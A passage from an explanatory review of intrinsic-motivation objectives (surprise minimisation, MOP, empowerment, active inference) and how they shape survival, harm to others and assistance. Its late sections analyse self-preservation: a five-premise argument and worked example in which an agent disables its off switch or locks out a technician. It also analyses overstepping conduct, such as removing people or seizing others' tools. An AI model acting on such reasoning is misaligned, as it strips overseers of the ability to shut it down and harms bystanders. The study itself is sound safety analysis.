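The environment can also reverse an MOP agent's behaviour while its objective stays the same. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made half of the four-legged robot's arena noisy. On that side, each measurement of the robot's body jumped up or down by a set percentage, with equal odds. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of ln 2 nats whatever the size of the jump, so bigger jumps made a fall more likely without increasing the agent's state entropy. With jumps of 1 per cent, agents that valued state entropy preferred the noisy half.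 With jumps of 5 or 7 per cent, agents that gave state entropy only a small weight avoided it.

### Agents that choose whether to raise or lower surprise

If surprise minimisers do well in unstable environments and novelty seekers do well in stable ones, an agent could try to work out which kind it is in. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues built such an agent in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Glen Berseth, who led the earlier work on surprise minimisation, co-wrote the paper.

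Their method works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers run an agent that acts at random and measure the average entropy of the states it visits, H_rand.
2. At the start of each episode, the adaptive agent chooses a direction. It will earn either log p(s), which rewards familiar states, or −log p(s), which rewards unfamiliar ones.
3. After the episode, it measures the entropy H of the states it visited and gives the chosen direction a score of |H − H_rand|/H_rand.
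4. It usually chooses the direction with the higher average score, with a bonus for a direction it has rarely tried.

The score is high when the agent makes its surroundings either much more or much less predictable than a random agent would. Suppose the agent can lower the entropy to 4 by minimising surprise or raise it to 12 by maximising surprise. If the random agent's entropy is 10, minimising scores 0.6 and maximising scores 0.2, so the agent minimises. If the random agent's entropy is 5, minimising scores 0.2 and maximising scores 1.4, so the agent maximises.

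Hugessen and colleagues tested this in two simple grid worlds. The first was a maze with one exit. Agents that always minimised surprise learned to stand still, the dark-room behaviour that critics of surprise minimisation predicted. Agents that always maximised surprise explored the maze and found the exit, and the adaptive agent learned to do the same.

In the second, butterflies fly around at random and the agent can catch them. A surprise minimiser catches butterflies, because each catch leaves fewer things that can move unpredictably. A surprise maximiser avoids them. On a large 32-by-32 map, a random agent caught few butterflies, so catching them made a big difference to the entropy. The adaptive agent chose to minimise surprise and caught more than half. On a small 10-by-10 map, even a random agent caught most of the butterflies. Avoiding them made about as much difference as catching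 them, and the adaptive agent learned to avoid them.

The number of butterflies on the large map had a similar effect. When they were very sparse, the agent minimised surprise and caught nearly all of them. When they were very dense, it maximised surprise and left them alone. In between, it switched between the two. Its objective was the same in every case, but someone who had watched it only on the sparse map would have wrongly predicted its behaviour on the dense one.

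The agent's rule still comes from its designers, and it resembles a preference for control. Unlike empowerment, though, the score measures only how much the agent makes its surroundings more or less predictable, whichever is easier, and not whether the change is useful.

In *Tetris*, the adaptive agent chose to minimise surprise and learned to survive. Hugessen and colleagues then tried five simplified Atari games that they had not selected for being stable or unstable. The agent usually chose to raise or lower entropy depending on which direction allowed the larger change. In *Freeway*, a game about crossing a busy road, it scored about as well as an agent trained on the game's own reward. But in *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, an agent trained on the game's reward had about the same entropy as a random agent, so controlling entropy is of little help in learning such games.

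### One reward that explores first and settles later

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object to switching between two opposite rewards. After a switch, the same state earns a different reward although nothing in the world has changed, so the learning algorithm has a changing target. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the agent observe which reward is currently in use, but their agent still has to choose between two separate objectives.

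Furutanpey and Dustdar propose a single reward that should produce both kinds of behaviour. For each action, the reward is the information the agent expects to gain about how the world works, minus a weight λ times the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew this completely. The expected information gain equals the expected surprise minus that remaining randomness.

For example, suppose a covered sign permanently shows one of two pictures, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent expects 1 bit of surprise from looking at the sign and can eliminate all of it by learning, so the reward is 1. A screen that shows one of the two pictures at random also carries 1 bit of expected surprise, but learning cannot reduce it. If the agent already knows that the screen is random and λ is 0.5, looking at the screen earns −0.5. The agent therefore looks at the sign first. Once it knows the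 picture, looking at the sign earns 0, which is still better than looking at the screen.

On this account, the agent explores first, then minimises surprise once it has learned how its surroundings work. This could explain why an agent might not need to switch objectives, but the agent would still tend to settle. If it already knew how the three rooms worked, the closet would be worth 0, the workshop −2.8λ and the hall −138.6λ, so it would enter the closet, just as the surprise minimiser does. The new reward gives it a reason to inspect all three rooms before choosing one, if it can.

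### Which predictions survive a change of environment

The three objectives disagreed about the original rooms, but small changes to the rooms make the objectives agree. Suppose the closet's roof develops a harmless leak, so that at each step the agent sees one of four puddle patterns at random. Suppose also that the hall now has a 2 per cent chance of killing the agent at each step, and that the workshop stays the same.

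| | Leaking closet | Dangerous hall | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-state surprise (discounted total, nats) | 138.6 | 48.9 | 2.8 |
| Action entropy (discounted total, nats) | 0 | 46.5 | 69.7 |
| Empowerment (bits per step) | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Survival reward (discounted total) | 100 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

The surprise minimiser, the MOP agent and the empowerment agent now all choose the workshop. Their objectives haven't changed, but an observer can no longer tell from their choice which objective each one has. Predicting where an agent will go, or whether it will keep still, therefore requires knowing both its objective and its environment.

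A more reliable prediction is that a surprise minimiser will usually visit a narrower range of states than a random agent. This held in eight of the nine environments for which Berseth and colleagues report an entropy gap, although in *Berzerk* the reduction was smaller than the variation between training runs. In Hugessen and colleagues' experiments, the surprise minimiser also had the lowest entropy, or close to it, in every environment. So we can reasonably expect such an agent to become stable in the sense of visiting few states, but it may still be active. The same objective led one agent to stand still in a maze and another to catch butterflies.

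The theory predicts that an MOP agent will keep varying its behaviour when several options are about equally good. This follows from the softmax rule and does not depend on the layout of the world. The theory doesn't predict in general whether the agent will roam or stay in one room, because that depends on where it can keep acting.

An agent that maximises empowerment will avoid a place where its actions make no difference if it can reach one where they do. That prediction holds in both versions of the three rooms, but only for alternatives within the agent's planning horizon. We also can't tell from it whether the agent will stay in one place, as the gripper did, or travel to collect materials.

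None of these objectives guarantees low risk. After the changes, the leaking closet is the only room where the agent cannot die, and only the agent with the survival reward chooses it. The other three choose a room where they can expect to live for about 100 steps.

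## Where the drive to survive comes from

Many of the agents described so far eat, dodge attackers or keep their balance, although their objectives have no term for staying alive. They usually do this because the score they expect from living is higher than the score their designer gave to death. If death is worth 0 and every living step is worth c, an endless life is worth c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore avoids death if c is positive, seeks it if c is negative and has no preference if c is 0.

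In a world without death, a designer can add 5 to the reward for every step without changing the best policy, because every policy's total discounted reward rises by 5/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If rewards stop at death, the same change gives the agent 5 more for each extra step it lives. This effect disappears if the designer also adds 5 to every step after death. An agent's drive to survive therefore depends on the difference in reward between a step when it is alive and a step when it is dead.

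### Scoring the same four actions in different ways

Suppose an agent always has four equally good actions while it is alive, and only "stay" once it is dead. Under MOP with no weight on state entropy, each step alive is worth ln 4 = 1.386 nats and each step dead is worth ln 1 = 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an endless life is worth 138.6 nats, and the agent loses all of it by dying.

The gap between living and dead steps disappears if the designer instead scores action entropy relative to a default policy that chooses evenly among the available actions. An agent that also chooses evenly then scores 0 on both kinds of step, as in the earlier comparison.

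Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that changing the default policy restores the gap between living and dead steps. If the default spreads its choices evenly over the same four actions everywhere, including in death, where three of them are impossible, a living step still scores 0 but a dead one scores −ln 4. The agent then behaves just like the MOP agent, because each step's score is the MOP score minus the same constant. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find this version hard to justify, because its default policy includes actions the agent cannot take.

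| Objective | Endless life (nats) | Death (nats) | Life minus death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 138.6 | 0 | 138.6 |
| Action entropy relative to a default over the available actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action entropy relative to a default over four actions everywhere | 0 | −138.6 | 138.6 |
| Log-probability of the next state, with four equally likely states | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |

The last row shows a surprise minimiser in an environment it cannot predict. When states are discrete, its score is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above 0 because a probability is never above 1. If death scores 0, the agent can at best equal that score by living, and only if it predicts everything perfectly.

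Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that an MOP agent's return cannot fall below 0, the return from death, as long as the weight on action entropy is positive and the weight on state entropy is not negative. Living is therefore never worse than dying for such an agent. A negative weight on state entropy, which they describe as an approximation to empowerment, removes this guarantee. An agent whose only action leads at random to one of four spots would then lose 1.386 nats per step, so dying would give it a higher return. Empowerment itself cannot be negative, because it is a mutual information.

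However, neither MOP nor empowerment rewards survival itself. A harmless place with one action and one outcome, like the closet in the three-room example, is worth 0 under both objectives, the same as death. Suppose an MOP agent must choose between such a place and a room that offers four actions but kills it with probability 0.99 at every step. The deadly room is worth 1.386/(1 − 0.99 × 0.01) = 1.40 nats and the harmless place is worth 0, so under the softmax rule the agent enters the deadly room four times out of five. An agent with the survival reward would value the deadly room at 1.01 and the harmless place at 100.

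### When ending the episode pays

The experiments on surprise minimisation show that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on how the setup handles death. Without the safeguards that Berseth and colleagues added, their agent ended games early. In *Tetris*, it learned to lose by quickly piling pieces into a single tower, which kept entropy low.

The sign of the reward is another possible explanation, at least in *Tetris*. The agent's reward there is a sum of log-probabilities over 40 cells, so it is never positive. If each cell contributes −0.1 nats on average, the reward is −4 nats per step and −2,000 over a full episode of 500 steps, before discounting. A game lost after 20 steps totals only −80, so the agent can get a higher total reward by losing early. Continuing the episode after a loss removed this incentive, but the results do not show how much of the original behaviour came from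 the sign and how much from the appeal of familiar states.

For the simulated robots, the sign is not fixed. Berseth and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each measurement, and the height of a bell curve, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. Leaving out a constant, the reward for one measurement s is

r = −ln σ − (s − μ)²/(2σ²)

where μ is the mean of the measurements so far and σ their standard deviation. If a joint angle varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the reward averages 1.80 nats per step. If the designer records the same angle in degrees, σ becomes 5.73 and the average falls to −2.25. Nothing about the robot has changed, but the measurement now gives it a reason to end the episode instead of prolonging it. The constant that the formula leaves out matters in the same way. Including it would lower the reward by 0.92 nats per measurement at every step.

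Units and constants make no difference if the agent cannot affect the length of the episode, so the fixed-length robot runs are especially informative. In the main runs, a fall could end the episode, so a positive reward per step might have been enough to teach the robot to stay up. With fixed lengths, the robot gained no extra steps by staying up, but it still fell less on the cliff and the pedestal. In those two tests, the agent avoided falling because falling was unpredictable. The treadmill runs provide no evidence for this, because the agent had trouble learning there under fixed lengths.

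Novelty seekers raise the opposite problem, because their rewards are usually positive. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes agents trained to seek events that they predict badly, in eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.* Learning algorithms normally receive a "done" signal when an episode ends, which means that no further reward will follow. According to the paper, this signal can leak information about the game's true reward, and many Atari games become too simple if experimenters leave it in. An agent that gets a positive reward at every step and nothing after death will learn to stay alive, whatever it is curious about.

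The experimenters therefore removed the signal. The agents then treated death as one more transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". They did avoid dying, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. They also collected points in these games without any training on the score.

This kind of survival depends on what the agent would leave behind by dying. Suppose a new level earns a curious player 2 units of prediction error per step and the opening scene earns 0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, carrying on is worth 200 and restarting is worth 50, so the player stays alive. If it gets stuck in a dull corner that earns 0.1, carrying on is worth only 10, and the player does better to jump into a pit and restart. A predictable opening scene discourages a curious player from dying but attracts a surprise minimiser. These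 results apply only where death is a restart, because an agent that dies for good never returns to the opening scene.

### Active inference as a survival reward

An active inference agent avoids death because death is far from the states it prefers. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is the survival reward in another notation. They assume that the agent can see its state, so there is no ambiguity term, and that it plans over an unlimited, discounted future. The proof runs as follows:

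1. If q(s′) is the agent's preference for the next state s′, its expected free energy is G(s) = E[ln p(s′|s, a) − ln q(s′) + γG(s′)].
2. In a deterministic world, the next state has probability 1, so ln p(s′|s, a) is 0. Only −ln q(s′) + γG(s′) remains.
3. Minimising G is the same as maximising V = −G, which gives V(s) = max [ln q(s′) + γV(s′)], where the maximum is over actions.
4. This is the ordinary Bellman equation for an agent whose reward is ln q(s′).
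5. If the agent prefers all living states equally and death much less, the reward has only two values. Shifting and rescaling them to 1 and 0 turns them into the survival reward without changing the best policy.

Suppose the agent spreads almost all its preference evenly over 100 living states and gives death one part in a million. A living step is worth ln 0.01 = −4.6 and a dead one ln 0.000001 = −13.8. With γ = 0.99, an endless life is worth about −461 and death −1,382, so the agent tries to live. Since living steps also have negative value, it avoids death only because dead steps keep counting and are worth even less. If a programmer stopped the episode at death and recorded a 0, the same preferences would make dying the best outcome.

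In the pole-balancing test, the active inference agent accordingly behaved more like the survival agent as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made it look further ahead. If its preferences are uneven, the agent still maximises an ordinary reward in a deterministic world, but that reward includes more than survival. In a random world, the second step of the proof does not hold and the equivalence fails.

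In the random world of the two food corners, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the penalty for starving at 100, although the agent's preferences implied about 1,382. A dead agent repeats the same state forever, so the penalty G⁺ should satisfy G⁺ = −ln P + γG⁺, where P is the agent's preference for being dead. With P set to one in a million and γ = 0.99, this gives 13.8/0.01. A penalty of 100 corresponds to P = exp(−100 × 0.01) = 0.37, while a penalty of 0 would make death as acceptable as any other state. Their agent therefore treated the step into death as highly undesirable but the time afterwards as only moderately so.

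The agent preferred near-starvation when death had no penalty and the agent's precision was low, probably partly because each step it stays alive worsens its score under this objective. Each food corner that the agent cannot see adds ln 2 = 0.69 nats of ambiguity per step, and death would end this ambiguity without a penalty. At very high precision, however, the size of the death penalty hardly affected the agent's behaviour, because it added nearly the same amount to the score of every action.

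### Kiefer's hidden constraint

MOP's proponents say that their agent needs no such penalty, since a dead agent has nothing left to vary. Kiefer argues that this relies on an unstated assumption. In the MOP simulations, a dead agent has one action and one outcome forever, so death has zero entropy. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and its matter drifts towards thermal equilibrium, the state with the highest entropy. Kiefer concludes that an agent that maximises entropy should be drawn to death, unless it starts with a distinction between itself and its environment.

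He finds that distinction in the way MOP divides the world into actions and states. The division requires an agent with a set of available actions, and the agent must preserve itself to keep using them. On this reading, MOP contains a survival constraint much like the one that is explicit in the preferences of active inference.

The strength of this argument depends on which entropy the agent counts. Suppose a dead body's matter falls at random into one of 1,000 arrangements at every step, and the modeller counts this as state entropy. With γ = 0.99 and a weight of β on state entropy, death is then worth 691β nats. A life with four reliable actions is worth 138.6 nats, so death is the better option once β exceeds about 0.2. With β = 0, as in most of the MOP experiments, the decay adds nothing, because a corpse takes no actions. Even then, the modeller has to decide which events count as the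 agent's actions and when the agent loses them.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote largely accept the description in Kiefer's paper. They say that MOP has no explicit preference for survival, but that its treatment of terminal states creates a similar mechanism. The agent avoids a terminal state if its only action there leads back to the same state, because it would have no future variety. They think both theories combine pressure to explore with pressure to stay viable, and maintain that MOP does this without engineered rewards or strong preferences.

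They have a point about the number assigned to death. Once the modeller gives a dead agent one action and one outcome, the value of death must satisfy V = ln 1 + γV, and the only solution is 0. In the active inference agent, by contrast, they could replace the consistent penalty of 1,382 with 100. But they do not explain why the modeller should give a dead agent only one action, which is the assumption Kiefer questions.

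### An agent that has always survived

Death can have a value of 0 even if nobody chose that value. AIXI is a mathematical model of a universally intelligent agent. It considers every program that could explain what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Some of these programs never produce another observation, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

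*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its own chance of dying. If AIXI gives one possible observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3, the missing 0.1 is its estimated chance of dying. The paper proves that, for a value-maximising agent, this is equivalent to adding a death state with a reward of 0.

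The sign argument therefore also applies to AIXI. If its rewards run from 0 to 1, it has a reason to stay alive. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes them run from −1 to 0, which gives it a reason to die, although it still ranks living outcomes in the same order.

AIXI can have a reason to stay alive and still be bad at judging danger. The paper also proves that AIXI becomes increasingly confident that its environment is safe, and that its estimate of the chance of dying along its actual history tends to 0. This happens regardless of the true chance, because a living agent has only ever observed itself surviving. Suppose an agent starts out giving equal probability to a safe world and one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. If it is still alive after 50 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 0.5 per cent. But someone watching 1,000 such agents in the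 dangerous world would have seen about 995 of them die within 50 steps.

The paper gives an example in which AIXI continues to assign a high probability of death to courses of action it has not taken. An agent with positive rewards and such beliefs would have good reason to stick to its routine. It would look stable and cautious, but the routine might be dangerous, and surviving it would make the agent more confident in it.

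### Safe behaviour from a reward of zero

A zero reward did not keep the random walker in the four-room world alive, but some agents trained on a zero reward do behave safely. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without letting the agent try actions itself. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, on many benchmark datasets, this method can produce safe and effective policies even when the recorded rewards are all zero or the negatives of the true ones. Agents that learn by acting are usually much more sensitive to the choice of reward.

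The drive to survive comes partly from pessimism. An offline learner cannot test actions that its recordings do not cover, so the algorithm assigns them low values. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of 0 and the algorithm values anything unrecorded at −100. The agent then has a reason to keep to the recorded behaviour, even though its reward never varies. The same can happen with a negated reward. A robot that loses 1 point for every step it stays upright would normally do best to fall over at once. But if falling takes it outside the recordings, and the algorithm values that below staying upright forever at −1 per step, the robot should stay upright.

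"Survival" here means staying within the recorded behaviour over the long term. Whether that is safe depends on what the recordings contain. The paper proves that, for a given class of rewards, certain conditions on the data allow the agent to find a safe and nearly optimal policy using any reward in the class, even if the class does not include the true reward. Roughly, the conditions require that there be few ways to stay within the recorded behaviour indefinitely, and that those ways be good.

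Common methods of collecting data can help meet these conditions by accident. If researchers stop recording a walking robot whenever it falls, the recordings show nothing after the fall, so a pessimistic learner has a reason to keep walking. If they keep recording while the robot lies on the floor for hours, the data include lying there, and a learner with zero reward has no reason to prefer walking.

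The paper advises researchers to account for this effect when they interpret benchmark results, since a policy may perform well more because of the recordings than because of the reward. For the same reason, the result is only limited evidence about how agents without a task behave. A learner trained with zero reward on recordings of careful drivers may drive carefully, but if the recordings came from a reckless driver who happened never to crash, nothing in the training would lead it to slow down.

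## Whether an agent that is stable is also safe for others

A driving policy copied from a reckless driver might keep its own car on the road for years while forcing others off. The objectives described so far could also let an agent stay stable while harming others, because none of them includes a term for anyone else's welfare. Other people affect the agent's score only if they change what it can predict, which actions it can take or how much it controls.

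### Withdrawing from people or removing them

An agent that minimises surprise can deal with an unpredictable person by leaving, shutting the person out or making the person easier to predict. Suppose a visitor stands in one of four places at random, which adds 2 bits of surprise per step, or 200 bits over 100 steps. Moving to an empty room would add 30 bits from unfamiliar views, while locking the visitor in a cupboard would add only 10. The visitor's distress doesn't affect either total, so the agent would use the cupboard. If the lock were stiff and using it added 40 bits, the agent would move out instead.

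Berseth and colleagues trained an agent that withdrew in some games and attacked in others. In the haunted house it looked for a room that its pursuers could not enter, but in *Doom* it learned to shoot enemies as well as dodge their fireballs. Hugessen and colleagues trained a surprise-minimising agent that removed butterflies even though they were harmless. None of these games included a bystander that the agent could either avoid or remove, so they don't show which an agent would choose if both were easy.

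A person's absence can also surprise a SMiRL agent. If a resident appears in nine-tenths of the frames the agent has recorded, a frame without the resident is far more surprising than one with them, so the agent has a reason to stop the resident from going out.

Berseth and colleagues suggest that their objective, which penalizes surprise, might help when a designer has specified a task reward badly, by discouraging "any unusual behavior that likely deviates from what the reward designer intended". They offer this as an idea for future work and have not tested it. It should help when the harmful action is also rare. For example, it would penalize a cleaning robot for throwing a vase if the robot's record contained only ordinary cleaning.

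But the suggested penalty applies to unusual behaviour whether or not it is harmful. It would discourage an agent from dragging someone out of a fire, while a harmful routine would become less surprising each time the agent repeated it. For example, the energy-price controller that Arnold and colleagues trained created daily peaks that were predictable but would be bad for the grid. An agent that starts with an empty record also has no information about what its designer considers normal, and filling the record with good behaviour would amount to specifying a task.

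### The fence and the pet

An MOP agent has no reason to make other people predictable, but it may harm them at random if they can't retaliate. For example, it might have ten equally good actions, one of which sets off a siren in a neighbour's flat. If the siren doesn't affect what the agent can do later, the agent sets it off on one step in ten. If the neighbour would respond by permanently halving the agent's options, a far-sighted agent would almost never set it off.

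The agent can take an interest in others if the designer gives weight to state entropy and includes those others in the state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this with a pet that moves at random in an arena divided by a fence. The fence blocks the pet when closed but never blocks the agent. In one corner, the agent has an extra action, which is to open or close the fence with a lever.

When only action entropy counted (β = 0), the fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. The agent gained nothing from the pet's movements, so the lever was useful only because it gave the agent more actions to choose from. The agent left the fence open more as the weight on state entropy increased. When state entropy counted as much as action entropy (β = 1), the fence was open almost all the time and the pet roamed both sides.

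Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some of its own variety by leaving the lever alone. In return, it gets a less predictable pet. A pet in the open has nine possible moves, so its next position has an entropy of ln 9 = 2.20 nats. If a closed fence beside it blocks three of them, the entropy falls to ln 6 = 1.79 nats. The agent gains from the difference whether or not the pet benefits. It would open the fence just as readily if there were a busy road on the other side, or if the pet were a toy with a random motor. It would have no reason to open the fence for a real pet that slept all day.

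The sign of the weight matters even more than its size. A negative weight on state entropy approximates empowerment. The pet's random movements would then lower the value the agent maximizes, so the agent would have a reason to keep the fence closed.

### When one agent's control costs another's

Seeking control need not harm anyone if there are enough resources for everyone. Two agents that can each enter any of four rooms, without getting in each other's way, have 2 bits of empowerment each. Conflict begins when they need the same things. If two agents divide eight tools equally, each has a choice of four, or 2 bits. If one agent then takes three tools from the other, its own empowerment rises to log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits and the other's falls to 0. An agent that maximises only its own empowerment would take the tools, even though it gains only 0.81 bits while the other loses 2.

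The agent in Craftax-Classic gathered wood and saplings, which would harm others if it left too little for them. An agent can also harm others by staying in one place. If it waits in the only opening between two halves of a map, it may block everyone else.

Other agents can reduce control simply by acting. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as interference. For a single measurement with normally distributed noise, their formula reduces to

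E = ½ log₂[1 + S/(N + I)]

where S is the strength of the agent's own signal, N is the noise in its sensor and I is the interference from others. With S = 15, N = 1 and no interference, empowerment is 2 bits. Interference of 4 reduces it to 1 bit. An agent could therefore increase its control by restraining its neighbours, even if they compete with it for nothing.

Shah and colleagues tested this with two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own hinge and sought control over its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing itself upright and hold the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could swing upright together, although each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. The objective was the same throughout, so whether one agent dominated or both cooperated depended on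 their relative strength.

The researchers also simulated a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are going. Without further control, the whole flock soon moved in one direction, and each agent lost most of its ability to choose its own heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher than in the flock without this control.

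The usual measure of order in a flock, the length of the average heading vector, would not detect this pattern. It is 1 if all the agents move the same way and 0 if their headings are random, but also 0 for two equal and opposite streams. A group of control seekers can settle into a stable arrangement that none of them aimed for. These agents controlled only their own headings and had no resources to hoard or people in their way, so the flock is weak evidence about how control seekers would treat others.

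Other agents can also add to an agent's control. If a partner gives a different, predictable reply to each of four messages, the sender has 2 bits of control over what it hears next. Belikov points out that two agents could have high empowerment just by exchanging such messages, without achieving anything useful. He also notes that submissive neighbours leave an agent's control intact, and that agents may divide a world into private territories. So a control seeker may gain more from obedient people than from absent ones. Belikov's perspective article doesn't test these cases. He adds that when every agent maximises its own empowerment, the group as a whole doesn't necessarily gain control.

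### The argument that agents will avoid shutdown

People's safety also depends on being able to switch an agent off. The reason that MOP agents have to avoid death carries over to an off switch if five premises hold:

1. Shutdown is permanent, which makes it an absorbing state.
2. The agent's model includes shutdown and the way its own actions affect the chance of it.
3. Each step spent switched off is worth zero.
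4. The agent expects a positive total score if it keeps running.
5. Preventing shutdown costs the agent less than it expects to lose by being shut down.

For an MOP agent that always has four equally good actions, an endless future has a value of 138.6 nats with γ = 0.99. A one-in-ten chance that someone will soon switch it off for good reduces that value by about 14 nats. If the agent can disable the switch with a fixed sequence of five moves, following the sequence loses it about 7 nats of action entropy, so it does better to disable the switch. With γ = 0.9, the same chance of shutdown reduces the value by only 1.4 nats and the five moves lose 5.7, so the agent does better to leave the switch alone. The two agents differ only in how much weight they give to the future, and neither calculation includes any hostility to people.

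The first premise is false if the agent is only paused, because it can act again once it is restarted. How much it loses depends on how its designer counts the time in between. If a pause lasts 100 steps and each scores zero, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 loses about 63 per cent of its future value. If the paused steps aren't counted, it loses nothing unless the world has changed for the worse by the time it restarts.

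The objective determines whether the third and fourth premises hold. They hold for an empowerment maximiser wherever it has any control, and for an MOP agent with more than one action, unless the designer scores its action entropy relative to the available actions. A novelty seeker has less to lose from shutdown as its world becomes familiar, and it might even try shutdown out of curiosity if its model represents being off as a state it has not seen.

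The fourth premise can fail for a surprise minimiser with discrete states. Its score is never positive, so if being off scores zero, it may have a reason to seek shutdown. That doesn't make it safe for others, because the quickest way to get switched off might be to damage something. We can learn little about permanent shutdown from the games that Berseth and colleagues' agents ended early, because those agents always restarted.

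In active inference, the designer sets how strongly the agent prefers being off. The designer could make shutdown as acceptable to the agent as running, which would remove its reason to resist. But if the preference for being off is too weak, the agent resists shutdown, and if it is too strong, the agent tries to get switched off. The value of running changes with the agent's circumstances, so the designer has to get this preference right for every situation the agent might meet.

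If shutdown is missing from the agent's model, the second premise fails, because the agent cannot plan to prevent something it cannot predict. It treats an off switch like any other object. It might still block shutdown for other reasons. A surprise minimiser might lock out a technician because visitors are unpredictable, and a control seeker might stack boxes in front of the switch while rearranging the room.

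Training can also teach an agent to avoid shutdown without an explicit model of it. If shutdowns cut some training episodes short, a standard learning algorithm will assign lower values to the actions that preceded them, as long as the lost steps would have earned a positive reward. An agent that never experienced a shutdown in training will not have learned to avoid it this way. But even if a capable agent's model initially leaves out shutdown, the agent could learn about it by watching what happens to other machines.

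Even when all five premises hold, they imply only that avoiding shutdown would raise the agent's score. Whether a trained agent tries to avoid shutdown for that reason depends on how well it plans and what it has learned.

### Making people's empowerment the objective

If an agent that maximises its own control can threaten other people's, a designer might tell it to maximise theirs instead. Daniel Polani, who helped introduce empowerment, and Christoph Salge proposed something similar in a 2017 paper that presents empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Those fictional laws forbid a robot to harm people, then require it to obey them and protect itself. "Harm" is hard to define for a machine, whereas empowerment is defined by a formula.

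The approach also appeals to people who build assistants, because an assistant could help its user without working out what the user wants. Du and colleagues developed it in *Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). Myers and colleagues (2024) later estimated a user's empowerment in more complicated settings, while Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a simpler objective based on the number of choices open to another agent.

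In the linked pendulums, when Shah and colleagues set the right-hand agent to maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand agent reached the upright position over a much larger range of strengths, including some at which it was too weak to get there alone. The stronger the helper was, the weaker the agent it could support.

A more ambitious version of the proposal would have a powerful AI maximise the empowerment of humanity. The argument for it resembles the power-seeking theorems. If control is useful for almost any long-term goal, then an AI that increases people's control will serve their long-term goals even without knowing them. The AI might need to learn only people's short-term preferences, because in the short term keeping options open can conflict with using them.

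Du and colleagues trained a copilot for a simulated lunar lander on a mixture of the game's reward and the pilot's empowerment. When empowerment had too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. The purpose of the flight is to land, but landing reduces the pilot's empowerment because a craft on the ground can go in fewer directions than one in the air.

A longer planning horizon could solve this problem. If fuel is limited and the pilot has years of work to do on the surface, hovering leads to a crash and landing opens up more possibilities. But a longer horizon makes another problem worse. A person whose savings could buy any one of 1,000 things has about 10 bits of empowerment and loses it by buying one, so a far-sighted assistant might never let its user spend anything. Shortening the horizon would bring back the hovering, so no single horizon suits both the pilot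 and the saver.

People also give up options on purpose. A protester who chains herself to a tree wants to be unable to leave, and a patient who refuses further treatment may give up every later choice. A defender of the proposal could answer that someone who wants to die would usually accept relief from their suffering instead, so an assistant that keeps them alive serves their deeper wishes. Even if that is right about many suicidal people, it does not apply to the protester, who is not suffering from anything the assistant could cure. The assistant would have to detect when its user has made a considered commitment, which requires inferring her goals after all.

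The proposal could also lead an assistant to change people. Someone who always takes the same one of four routes to work has 2 bits of potential empowerment but no effective empowerment, because her choice never varies. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment could raise its score by persuading her to choose at random. Maximising potential empowerment avoids this, because it counts the routes she could take, but the assistant could still change her values without lowering its score, as long as her abilities stayed intact. A very capable AI may often find it easier to make people rich than to alter their minds, but nothing in the objective protects people's values when altering them is easier.

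### Helping one person at another's expense

All these difficulties arise with a single user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a bystander who shares the user's surroundings. They define an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with a reference assistant.

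This measure differs from counting the places a person can reach. If an assistant takes over a lift and sends it to four floors in rotation, whatever anyone presses, a bystander can still get to every floor, but their button press transmits 0 bits instead of 2.

Yang and colleagues prove that an assistant disempowers a bystander if it chooses harmful trade-offs often enough. A trade-off is an action that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. If the assistant chooses such actions η more times than the reference assistant does, after discounting, and the bystander gains at most ε from everything else, the bystander is disempowered whenever ηδ > ε. For instance, if each trade-off lowers the bystander's empowerment by 0.4 bits, five extra trade-offs, after discounting, outweigh other gains of less than 2 bits. The result is of limited use for prediction, because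 one has to know how the assistant behaves to find η and ε.

Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on five-by-five grids containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander each followed a planned route to a goal, and a new goal appeared when they reached it. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. They trained the assistant twice on each layout, once to maximise the user's empowerment and once to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

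| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
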